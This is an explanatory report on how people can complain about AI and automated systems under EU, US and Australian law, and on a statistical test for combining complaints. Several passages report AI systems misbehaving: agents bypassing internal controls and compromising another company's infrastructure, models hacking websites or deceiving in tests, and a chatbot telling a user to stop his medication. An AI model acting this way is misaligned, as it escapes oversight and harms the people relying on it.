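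She could also turn to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about poor administration by EU bodies. In response to a complaint, the Ombudsman has opened an inquiry into the Commission's handling of the Act's code of practice. The Ombudsman can embarrass the Commission and recommend a remedy but cannot order it to investigate a chatbot.

### What a data protection complaint offers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives complainants much stronger rights on paper than the AI Act does. Under Article 77, people who believe that an organisation has unlawfully processed their personal data can complain to a data protection authority, which must inform them of the progress and outcome. Article 78 allows them to go to court if the authority does not handle the complaint, does not update them within three months, or issues a binding decision against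 them.

The European Parliament wanted much the same for AI. Its June 2023 version of the AI Act required authorities to inform complainants about progress and outcome, and it allowed complainants to sue after three months of silence. Both guarantees were dropped in negotiations with member states. The final text does allow more parties to complain, which gives authorities more potential sources of information. Parliament's version accepted complaints only from individuals or groups of individuals, and only about AI systems that related to them. Complainants may still be able to challenge an authority's silence under national administrative law, but the rules differ by country.

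Under the GDPR, such guarantees have not made enforcement quick or severe. *Data Protection Day* (2025), an analysis of official statistics from 2018 to 2023 by the Austrian privacy group noyb, found that an average of 1.3% of cases before data protection authorities ended in a fine. The rate ranged from 0.03% in the Netherlands to 6.84% in Slovakia. In 2022 alone, according to noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU*, authorities across Europe had 140,106 proceedings and issued 1,819 fines.

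Those figures include investigations that authorities started themselves, and a case can end well without a fine. Someone who complains that a company ignored a request for their data may be satisfied once the company hands it over. In Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters, 83% of cross-border complaints ended in "amicable resolution", according to Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech says Irish association*. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which produced that figure, considers settlements unsuitable for repeat offenders or cases that affect many people. A settlement with one complainant may not change how the company handles other people's data.

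Some authorities answer that they need more money and staff. noyb replies that the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines. That is a fair point against blaming budgets, but it covers only one country, and noyb brings many of these complaints itself and has an interest in tougher enforcement.

Delay is harder to dismiss. In August 2020, noyb filed 101 complaints about websites that sent visitors' data to the United States through Google and Meta tools. noyb's *101 complaints overview* (2023) shows that 73 were still pending three years later. noyb had won nine, partly won three, lost one and withdrawn five. The authorities had stopped investigating the other ten, mostly because the website no longer used the tool. These were difficult cross-border cases, so they may have taken longer than an ordinary complaint. But specialist lawyers brought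 them, and an ordinary complainant would have had less help in pressing for a decision.

noyb's *Annual Report 2025 out now!* (2026) describes how a complaint from 2018 about Meta reached the EU's General Court. The Irish authority had refused to examine one part of it, the use of sensitive data, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, told it to do so. The Irish authority sued the Board and lost in January 2025. It took almost seven years to establish that the authority had to investigate. Under the AI Act, that argument might never have started, because the equivalent body, the European AI Board, has only advisory and coordinating tasks, as Marcelin explains.

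The woman with the picture could usefully file a GDPR complaint as well, since a recognisable image of her is personal data. The data protection authority would at least have to tell her what it had done.

### When a general-purpose model causes the harm

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Articles 53 to 55 cover technical documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data. For the most advanced models, they add duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. These duties are the part of the Act closest to the concerns of people who worry about catastrophic failures.

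A person harmed by a model has no formal right to complain that its provider broke these rules. Article 89(2) gives that right to downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on another company's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires them to explain why they qualify and to supply enough information for an assessment. An advice charity or a bereaved parent could not show that they qualify, however good their evidence.

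An affected person's options depend on which company's product contained the model. If it was the developer's own chatbot, they can use the public form to complain about the chatbot as a system. They could allege, for example, that it used a banned form of manipulation or failed to disclose that it was AI, but not that the developer had neglected its systemic-risk assessment, even if that neglect caused the harm. If the model was inside another company's product, they can complain to a national authority about the product and hope that the product's maker complains about the model.

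That company may be reluctant to do so. PPC Land points out that it would be filing under its own name against a supplier it depends on, and that the supplier could gain access to the file. The Commission keeps personal data from these complaints for ten years after closing a case. A large software company might accept the risk if missing documentation was costing it money, but it has less reason to do so over harm to someone who is not its customer.

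When an agent escapes its limits during an internal test, there may be no product or downstream provider. An outsider who learned of it could still write to the AI Office, which can investigate model providers on its own initiative, or to the Act's scientific panel, whose independent experts can send the Office a formal alert, but no one would be required to reply.

### Other ways to get evidence or redress

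The Act offers so little to individual complainants partly because legislators assumed that other laws would help them. According to Recital 170 of the Act, EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people harmed by AI. EDRi had argued the opposite in 2022. The benefit claimant's ordinary remedy is to appeal the refusal, and the chances of winning depend heavily on whether the claimant can find out what the software did.

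Article 86 should eventually let people ask for an explanation when a deployer relies on a high-risk system for a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects, if they believe the decision has harmed their health, safety or rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It need not hand over code, training data or other people's results, so the explanation may reveal a mistake about a claimant's health without revealing a bias against disabled people in general.

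People probably cannot use Article 86 yet. It has applied since August 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system do not start until December 2027, and older systems that have not been changed are exempt for longer. Enforcement also looks weak. Article 99's list of fineable breaches, as Eduverse reproduces it, does not mention Article 86, so member states decide on the penalty. They also decide how far to fine public bodies, so a welfare agency that refuses to explain a decision might face no fine.

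The GDPR may serve the claimant better for now. It entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions, a right the EU Court of Justice has interpreted broadly. In December 2023 the court ruled that a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. This partly addresses EDRi's concern about officials who merely sign off a score, although a welfare agency could still argue that its staff exercise real judgement.

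A claimant can also take the case to a public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body. Article 77 gives these bodies access to documents that companies and deployers keep under the Act. If the documents do not show whether a high-risk system discriminates, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests.

Under the 2026 amendments, a rights body seeking documents under Article 77 now sends its request to the market surveillance authority, which must provide them without undue delay and obtain them from the company if necessary. This could spare a small equality body a legal dispute with a large supplier. But if a country has not named a market surveillance authority, the equality body has nowhere to send its request under the Act and must rely on any powers it has under other laws.

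People with the same complaint can sometimes act together through a consumer organisation. Article 110 brought the AI Act under the EU's directive on representative actions, with effect from 27 July 2026. Organisations approved by a member state can ask a court to stop an infringement or to order compensation for the consumers affected. The court can order the company to disclose evidence, and the organisation can use an authority's final decision as evidence that the infringement happened. A complaint that leads to such a decision could therefore help a group win compensation later, even if the person who filed it gained nothing directly.

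noyb now sees collective redress as its main new approach to enforcement and is preparing its first case, against the Austrian credit agency CRIF. The directive protects consumers against traders, though, so it suits borrowers with unfair credit scores better than people refused a benefit. A welfare agency deciding who receives public money is probably not a trader, and its claimants would have to rely on their own appeals or on whatever group actions national law allows.

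## How US agencies handle complaints about AI

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's, and no federal right to complain specifically about an AI system. People complain instead to agencies that deal with faulty products, loans and misleading advertising. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adds complaints to a database for investigators. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwards the complaints it receives to the company. A state attorney general may try to mediate or take the company to court.

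In March 2025, a woman in Utah told the FTC that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She wanted help to stop this and had not been able to find a phone number for OpenAI. Her complaint is one of several that Gizmodo obtained through a freedom of information request and included in *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*.

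### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC stores complaints about AI in Consumer Sentinel, a database it shares with other law enforcement agencies. In FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*, an FTC spokesperson said the agency does not respond to each complaint. Its staff use the complaints to decide what to investigate and to warn the public about fraud.

The woman could therefore expect neither a decision nor a message to OpenAI on her behalf. The design suits fraud, where each victim may lose little and investigators need to find the same trick in many places. It works poorly in an emergency, because an investigator may read the report months later or never.

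Complaints about AI were also few and varied. FedScoop obtained about 200 complaints about major AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. One customer paying Anthropic $100 a month said they could not start new chats, while others had confused xAI with cryptocurrency services. FedScoop could not verify the complaints, and the FTC spokesperson did not say whether the agency was using them to investigate any AI service.

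### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The CFPB deals only with financial products, so it could not have helped the family in Utah, but it could take a complaint from someone whose loan application a scoring system had wrongly rejected. WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026) describes the process. A person files online, by phone or by post, and the bureau normally passes the complaint to the company, which often replies within 15 days explaining what it has done. The person can comment on the reply, and the bureau adds the complaint to a public database without personal details. The company knows that a regulator can see its answer, although the bureau does not rule on who is right.

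The number of complaints more than doubled in 2025, to over 6.6 million, but the bureau reports that it still forwarded 97% of them within a day and that companies replied on time in 99% of cases. It is less clear whether people got what they needed. Monetary relief rose by only 12%, to about $105 million, so the average per complaint fell from roughly $29 to $16. Former staff think companies may no longer expect the bureau to pursue them.

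The fall in that average may exaggerate the problem. More than five million of the complaints concerned credit reports, where the usual remedy is a correction, not money. According to the CFPB, the three big credit reporting agencies closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. But the bureau found that companies had defined that category differently, so the increase is uncertain too.

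The CFPB lists AI tools that act for consumers among the causes of the surge in complaints, alongside credit repair firms and social media influencers. These tools can help people with real grievances who would otherwise have given up, but they can also help credit repair firms send thousands of near-identical complaints.

The bureau has responded by making it harder to file complaints. Notices introduced in February 2026 warn people not to complain about a credit report until they have disputed it with the credit reporting agency. The Consumer Federation of America objects in *CFPB Takes Steps to Reduce the Number of People Who Seek Help* (2026) that the notices also make people agree to legally dubious statements about their eligibility. By May 2026 the bureau had fewer than 1,200 employees, down from about 1,700 a year earlier. It had proposed cutting its staff to 556, of whom 81 would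 handle complaints.

Outsiders can also learn less from the complaints than before. For more than a decade, consumers could choose to have their own account of what happened published in the database. This practice ended on 14 August 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives and data visualizations* (2026). The CFPB argued that the accounts were unverified and one-sided and often caused confusion. Jacobs disagrees in *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers* (2026). As a data reporter at ProPublica, Jacobs had repeatedly used the accounts to find wider problems.

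The bureau must still collect, monitor and respond to complaints (Clark, 2026, *CFPB Ceases Publication of Complaint Narratives*), so its own staff can read the full text. But the database sorts complaints by financial product and type of problem, not by whether software made the decision. Researchers could once look for AI cases by searching the complaint narratives for words such as "algorithm" or "chatbot", but the public database no longer allows that.

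### State attorneys general

Many state attorneys general offer informal mediation. Their staff send a complaint to the business, ask for a response and forward it to the person who complained. This may recover a subscription fee, but the business can refuse to cooperate, and the office represents the state, not the person who complained. For the woman in Utah, mediation might at least have gotten her report to someone at OpenAI.

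Attorneys general can also investigate and sue under state consumer protection law. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. Later that month, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reported that several states had subpoenaed the company over user safety. Another eight states filed separate lawsuits on 14 October.

*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa alleges ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to commit suicide or hurt others. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. OpenAI responds that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

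A state can ask for far more than an individual could get from mediation. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation and a pause on testing advanced models (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement covering claims by nearly every state. It is unclear how much individual complaints contributed to the cases against OpenAI, since private lawsuits and news coverage had already drawn attention to the problem.

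Organisations can give attorneys general evidence that individual users would miss. The Consumer Federation of America and other groups sent a complaint about therapy chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio to the FTC and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of all 50 states. They alleged that the chatbots impersonated licensed therapists and supplied fabricated licence numbers. A user who believed a licence number was real would have seen no reason to complain.

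### The public side of California's portal

Developers and the public can both report critical safety incidents involving frontier models to California's disaster agency, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES runs a confidential portal for these reports under the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs both groups to the same link.

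The portal must ask for the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. In the legal text reproduced by Counsel Stack, Cal OES "shall" review developers' reports but "may" review reports from the public, so the law does not require officials to read any of the public reports.

Most of the harms that people describe to the FTC would not meet the law's definition. It covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, but only if death or injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls also count, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A delusional breakdown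 after weeks of conversation does not fit easily into any of these categories.

An outsider could plausibly report an injury that followed a loss of control, for example after seeing an AI agent interfere with hospital equipment. A company that found an agent in its network would have more difficulty reporting it. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, describe OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had bypassed internal controls and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Hugging Face could describe the damage to its own systems, but if nobody was hurt, the event would probably qualify as a reportable incident only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI. The best evidence of that would be in OpenAI's records.

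Cal OES gives no count of submissions on its page about the portal. From January 2027 it must produce an annual report with anonymised totals, but only for incidents it has reviewed, so it can leave out reports from the public that nobody opened. Incident reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist could not obtain them as Gizmodo obtained the FTC's. Publishing the number of reports from the public and how many of them an official had read seems unlikely to cause harm, though secrecy makes sense for the details of a stolen model.

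### ChatGPT and mental health

Psychological harm linked to ChatGPT is a rare case where both individual complaints and a developer's figures are public. Gizmodo asked the FTC for a year of complaints about ChatGPT, and the agency had received 93. Some people complained that they could not cancel a subscription or had fallen for fake ChatGPT sites. Others blamed bad advice from ChatGPT for a sick dog or burned skin.

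Gizmodo reproduced eight complaints, dated February to July 2025, to illustrate mental health problems. About six fit that description well. One of the others came from a self-described AI researcher who said ChatGPT had admitted to being dangerous, and another was mainly about stolen ideas.

The complaints describe effects that a company would struggle to see. A person in Virginia reported staying awake for more than 24 hours in fear of assassination after ChatGPT presented stories about murder and surveillance as real. A person in Pennsylvania with dangerously high blood pressure reported waiting for human support that ChatGPT had falsely promised. In a complaint that FedScoop published, a person described shaking uncontrollably after OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model and said a psychiatrist had adjusted their medication.

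The complaints are much weaker as evidence of how the product works. The FTC had removed identifying details, so Gizmodo could not check them. Some people also treated ChatGPT's statements about itself as proof. The person in Pennsylvania reported that ChatGPT had admitted to putting the brand before customers' well-being, but the chatbot could have made up this admission, just as it can make up a support request. A complaint from Washington state was presented as "testimony from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT may have helped to write it.

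OpenAI's estimates of how many weekly users show signs of a crisis date from October 2025, three months after the latest of those complaints. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put weekly users at 800 million earlier that month. Multiplying OpenAI's percentages by that number gives a rough count of the users showing these signs.

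| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some users fall into more than one row, so adding the numbers would count them more than once. Windows Central describes the 560,000 as people turning to ChatGPT for mental health help, but OpenAI's estimate does not show that, because someone can show signs of mania while asking about something else, such as a business plan.

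The gap between a handful of complaints and 560,000 users also doesn't show that almost nobody complains, because the two numbers cover different groups. OpenAI estimated how many users worldwide showed signs of a crisis, whether or not ChatGPT had contributed to it, while the FTC heard from people in the United States who blamed the product. The FTC could not tell from the complaints how many people in distress were using ChatGPT.

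Neither source shows that ChatGPT made anyone ill. A family may see a breakdown follow weeks of intense chatting, but the person may have been chatting more because they were already becoming ill. OpenAI's estimates have no comparison group. If 0.07% of similar people would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week without ChatGPT, the 560,000 would not be evidence against the product. A far lower expected share would be a reason to investigate. Researchers would need to follow similar users and non-users over time, or check whether symptoms changed after OpenAI altered the model.

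OpenAI can study how its model contributes to harm better than any complainant can. On more than 1,000 challenging mental health conversations, its automated tests rated the updated GPT-5 model's behaviour as acceptable 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. This is strong evidence that the earlier model could have responded better. But OpenAI set the standard and ran the test itself, and it chose difficult conversations, so 27% is not the rate for ordinary ones. The test also didn't measure how the answers affected users.

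### How consumer law can reach internal records

Consumer protection agencies can demand information that companies have not published. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about the effects of chatbots on children and teenagers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025). The FTC used a power intended for market studies, which generally end in a report and can take years (Claims Journal, 2025).

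On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena used to gather evidence before possible litigation. CBS News reports in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency confirmed the demands and that the investigation began that summer. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand was more than 50 pages long. The FTC wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies.

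On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). People at other AI companies received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026).

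The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which Merken and Scarcella explain could include concealing known dangers or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. To prove deception, investigators would compare what a company told its customers, including in marketing materials, with what it knew. Test results, incident logs and staff messages may contain evidence of what it knew. A record of an agent escaping during a test could matter in a consumer case even if no customer ever used that agent.

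The FTC can start an investigation without a complaint, and complaints do not appear to have prompted this one. Curi links the demands to incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. The developers themselves made several of these incidents public. Their disclosures seem to have alerted the government to the problem, and it then used a consumer protection law to demand the records.

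A consumer case still needs a connection to consumers. Merken and Scarcella note that a developer may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour in a test if there is no data breach, consumer harm, effect on investors or reporting rule for its industry. Deception is also easier to allege against a company that has made detailed promises about its safeguards, which could discourage companies from describing their safeguards at all. A subpoena sent months after an event can produce only records the company has kept.

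## How separate complaints become evidence of a pattern

When an authority receives 200 complaints about an automated system, they may stem from 200 unrelated mistakes or from one fault that has also harmed thousands of people who never complained. To tell which, the authority needs a way to compare the complaints with one another and some information about the people who didn't complain.

### Who does not complain

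It is hard to find good survey figures on how many people know that software helped decide their case, or know where to complain, and on how this differs by income, language or education. Some of the most useful evidence comes from Robodebt, a scheme the Australian government used to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. Its software used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, but the people it affected faced much the same obstacles as someone given a bad score by an AI system.

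In 2016, Australia's Department of Human Services sent 126,571 people debt notices under its new automated system. Between November 2016 and January 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about federal agencies, received 241 complaints about these debts, or about one for every 525 people sent a notice. Both counts come from the acting ombudsman's report, Glenn (2017), *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*.

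The ratio is approximate because the two periods differ, the count leaves out complaints from September and October, and some people complained elsewhere. Some of the debts may also have been correct. But even with five times as many complaints, fewer than 1% of the recipients would have complained.

Some people did not know they had grounds to complain. If a person did not enter their earnings for each fortnight, the system spread their income evenly over the period of employment. Glenn found that many complainants had not realised this. One of them, Mr S, accepted the tax office's figure online because the annual total was right. He was given a debt, which fell to zero after he supplied more detail. Someone who made the same mistake and paid without complaining would not appear in the ombudsman's figures.

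Others knew that something was wrong but could not easily respond. Until 20 January 2017, the department's letters did not give the helpline number for these debts. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients who could not answer the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. The department was supposed to exempt some vulnerable people or give them extra help, but the file markers that identified them often lapsed. So the people these debts could harm most were probably under-represented among complainants.

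The share of harmed people who complain varies, so more complaints do not necessarily mean more harm. If an agency's software harms 1,000 people in one city and 2% complain, the authority receives 20 complaints. If it harms 4,000 people in another city and 0.25% complain, the authority receives 10. An official comparing only these totals would send investigators to the first city, even though the software harmed four times as many people in the second.

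Changes in the number of complaints over time can mislead in the same way. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Answers to Written Questions on Notice* (2017) put the total at 331 by the end of March 2017, so only 90 arrived in February and March, an average of 45 a month, down from about 80. The department had paused the system in January to improve it, and its letters now included the helpline number. But it still averaged people's income, which was the main fault.

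### What people complained about in the Robodebt case

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the second half. The tax office's record shows A$26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 of earnings in every fortnight on benefits. Unless they can prove otherwise, they receive a demand to repay money they were entitled to.

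The department had matched benefit and tax records for years, but staff used to investigate only the 20,000 or so most suspicious mismatches a year. With the new system, the department expected to handle about 783,000 in 2016–17. It saved money by no longer asking employers for wage records, so recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left six years earlier.

Glenn describes the case of Ms H, who stopped working for a business in November 2010. The system averaged her pay across the whole financial year and produced a debt of A$5,874.53. She sent in bank statements and a contract, but a debt collection agency still demanded immediate payment. Staff told her that she needed payslips from the business, which had since changed owners several times. Centrelink, the benefits service, had already confirmed her leaving date in December 2010. It cut her debt to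 zero in January 2017.

Most of the complaints in Glenn's report concern problems such as long waits on the phone, confusing letters, missing payslips and staff who sent people back to a website they could not use. The people affected could describe these failings well, but few could have known that averaging conflicted with social security law.

Complaints about Centrelink as a whole rose from 835 in July 2016 to 1,563 in January 2017. InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023) reports that Louise Macleod, a former senior official in the ombudsman's office, testified that a dramatic jump in complaints had triggered the investigation. Her office was already sending the department detailed questions on 22 December 2016, about three months after the fully automated system began to roll out, which is fast for a complaint channel.

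But the subject of the complaints also shaped the investigation. Glenn concentrated on whether people could understand and use the system, and recommended better letters and more help. He accepted that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it made each decision. He also pointed out that about 20% of the people contacted owed nothing, about the same as under the old manual process.

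That comparison was less reassuring than it looked. If the share stayed at 20%, the number of people contacted about a debt they did not owe would rise from about 4,000 a year to more than 150,000. The 20% figure also left out people who did not reply, or who could not find their payslips and ended up with an inflated debt.

### Why Robodebt continued after the warning

The government had better evidence than any complainant. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which handled benefits policy, had advised that averaging might be unlawful. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, found that officials gave the ombudsman a false explanation of why that advice no longer applied. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the department, intentionally misled the ombudsman during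 the 2017 investigation.

The ombudsman's office also made mistakes. According to The Canberra Times, the royal commission criticised Glenn for not resolving whether the scheme was legal and for leaving draft text on that question out of the final report. Complaints had prompted the investigation, but the commission concluded that it "did more harm than good", because supporters of the scheme could use a report with no clear finding on the law to deflect criticism.

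Ministers could also have acted. The New Daily (2023) reports that the royal commission found that Christian Porter, then the social services minister, misled the public about the rate of complaints and the scheme's lawfulness. If he had promptly asked for legal advice in early 2017, the scheme would probably have ended. Meanwhile, tribunals were ruling against averaging in individual cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia notes, but the department kept using it for everyone else.

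The Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser on such questions, told the government in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. That was almost three years after the ombudsman's first detailed questions. The scheme ended in mid-2020.

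Most of the harm probably came after the warning. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews of people's income before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards, or 81% of the total. These figures don't measure wrongful debts, but the department states that most people were targeted in the later period. The scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to a Senate inquiry's report, *Accountability and justice*. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million.

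Robodebt was therefore mainly a failure to act. Complaints revealed trouble within months, even though they came from only a tiny fraction of those affected. They did not expose the legal flaw, but other people in government already knew about it. More complaints might have added to the political pressure, but the Department of Social Services would not have learned anything new from them about its own legal advice.

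The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments publish plain explanations of automated decisions and open the rules behind them to independent experts, which would help people recognise an error. It also recommended that officials have a legal duty to help the ombudsman, and that agencies have a system for spotting tribunal rulings that raise wider legal questions. The government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since carried out the recommendations on how agencies respond to the ombudsman.

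### A test for over-represented groups

Centrelink could cancel Ms H's debt without finding out how many other people had similar debts. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that this weakness is common because many reporting systems do not deliberately combine the reports they receive, and that those systems appear to have had little wider effect.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to combine reports as they arrive. The method compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone subject to the system. If disabled people make up 20% of benefit claimants but half of those who complain about a scoring tool, they are over-represented by a factor of 2.5.

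The authority starts by choosing a factor, β, that it would consider worrying. For each group, it then tests two hypotheses:

Null hypothesis: share of reports ≤ β × share of all claimants

Alternative: share of reports > β × share of all claimants

An ordinary significance test would not work well here because it assumes that someone collects all the data and then tests them once. If an authority reran the test after every new complaint, the chance of a false alarm would keep growing. Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which allow for repeated checks.

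The simpler of their tests counts the group's reports. It flags the group if the count exceeds the number expected at the limit set by β, plus a margin for chance. The other test works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. Each group has a score, which starts at 1 and changes with every report:

new score = old score × (1 + λ × (x − β × s))

Here s is the group's share of all claimants, and x is 1 if the report comes from a member of the group and 0 if it does not. The stake, λ, lies between 0 and 1, and the method adjusts it based on earlier reports. The authority flags a group once its score reaches the number of groups divided by α, the overall risk of a false alarm it will accept. It can stop at the first flag or keep looking for other groups.

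This rule works because the score does not grow on average when the null hypothesis is true. A theorem Jean Ville published in 1939 then limits the chance that the score will ever reach a high value, however many times the authority checks it.

### A worked example

Suppose an authority is monitoring ten groups of benefit claimants and accepts a 10% risk of at least one false alarm. A group's score must then reach 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100. Disabled people make up 20% of claimants and the authority sets β at 1.5, so it tests whether they account for more than 30% of reports. λ stays at 1 to simplify the arithmetic.

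Each report from a disabled claimant multiplies the score by 1 + (1 − 0.3) = 1.7, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. After two reports from disabled claimants the score is 2.89, and a third report, from a claimant who isn't disabled, lowers it to 2.02.

If the reports keep alternating between disabled and other claimants, starting with a disabled person, the score passes 100 at the 49th report. The strict version of the counting test would need about 110 reports to reach the same conclusion. If disabled people sent exactly 30% of reports, the average multiplier would be 0.3 × 1.7 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 1, so the score would not tend to rise. If they sent 20%, in proportion to their numbers, ten typical reports would cut the score to about a sixth.

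The test takes much longer to flag smaller groups, so a small minority could be harmed for a long time before the authority notices. If a minority made up 2% of claimants and 5% of reports, it would be over-represented by the same factor of 2.5 as the larger group. But even with the best possible stake, the authority would need roughly 800 reports on average to flag it, compared with about 50 for the larger group.

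A flag shows that a group is over-represented among the reports. To conclude that the system harms the group more often, the authority has to make an assumption about who reports. Dai and colleagues divide a group's reporting rate by its rate of harm and compare the result with the same ratio for the whole population. If the group's ratio is at most b times the overall one, then:

group's rate of harm ÷ average rate of harm ≥ β ÷ b

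If disabled claimants send up to 25% more reports for a given amount of harm than claimants in general, b is 1.25. A flag at β = 1.5 then means that the system harms them at least 1.2 times as often as average. If b is 1.5, the lower limit falls to 1, so the flag is no longer evidence of extra harm.

### Results on vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first applied the tests to reports in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), the US database of possible vaccine side effects. They selected reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination and divided vaccinated people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β = 2, the betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk.

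The test might therefore have identified the group sooner than researchers did. But Dai and colleagues knew which side effect to look for, whereas an authority in early 2021 would have needed doctors' case studies to direct it to myocarditis. VAERS also receives mandatory reports from health professionals and manufacturers, who can recognise a condition that a patient might experience only as chest pain. A database that relied on the public alone might have had far fewer useful reports.

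The second dataset covered about 183,000 applicants for US mortgages at three large lenders in 2019. Dai and colleagues divided them into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and defined harm as being refused a loan despite having low debts relative to income. The data contained no complaints, so they simulated three patterns of reporting among refused applicants. The table shows average results for the betting test over 100 runs. "Relative harm" is the rate of harm in the first group flagged, divided by the average rate.

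| Who reports | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | Relative harm, β = 1.2 | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | Relative harm, β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused a loan | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test flagged groups that had suffered more harm, even when most reports came from people whom a lender might reasonably have refused. But in that case it flagged groups sooner, and at β = 1.8 the groups it flagged were less severely harmed, so an early flag does not show that a problem is serious. A faster but less strict version of the counting test did worse. With β = 1.6 and reports mostly from people with poor finances, the first group it flagged had suffered only 5% more harm than average.

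The number of reports needed also rises steeply with β. Dai and colleagues suggest starting with a low value and retesting at higher ones, and their method keeps the repeated tests statistically valid. An AI regulator with a few hundred complaints could probably detect a large disparity in a large group, but little else.

The test detects only differences between groups, so it may not flag a system that harms every group at the same rate, even if the system is very harmful. Existing monitoring of vaccines and medicines more often compares reports with a historical rate, which can reveal a general increase. An authority would probably want both kinds of comparison.

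### What can distort the results

Differences in willingness to report are the hardest problem. Suppose the scoring tool harms disabled claimants twice as often as others, but those who are harmed are half as likely as other harmed claimants to report it. The two effects cancel out, so disabled people send 20% of reports, the same as their share of claimants, and the test does not flag them. This is a realistic danger for the people Community Legal Centres Australia describes, who could not even answer a letter.

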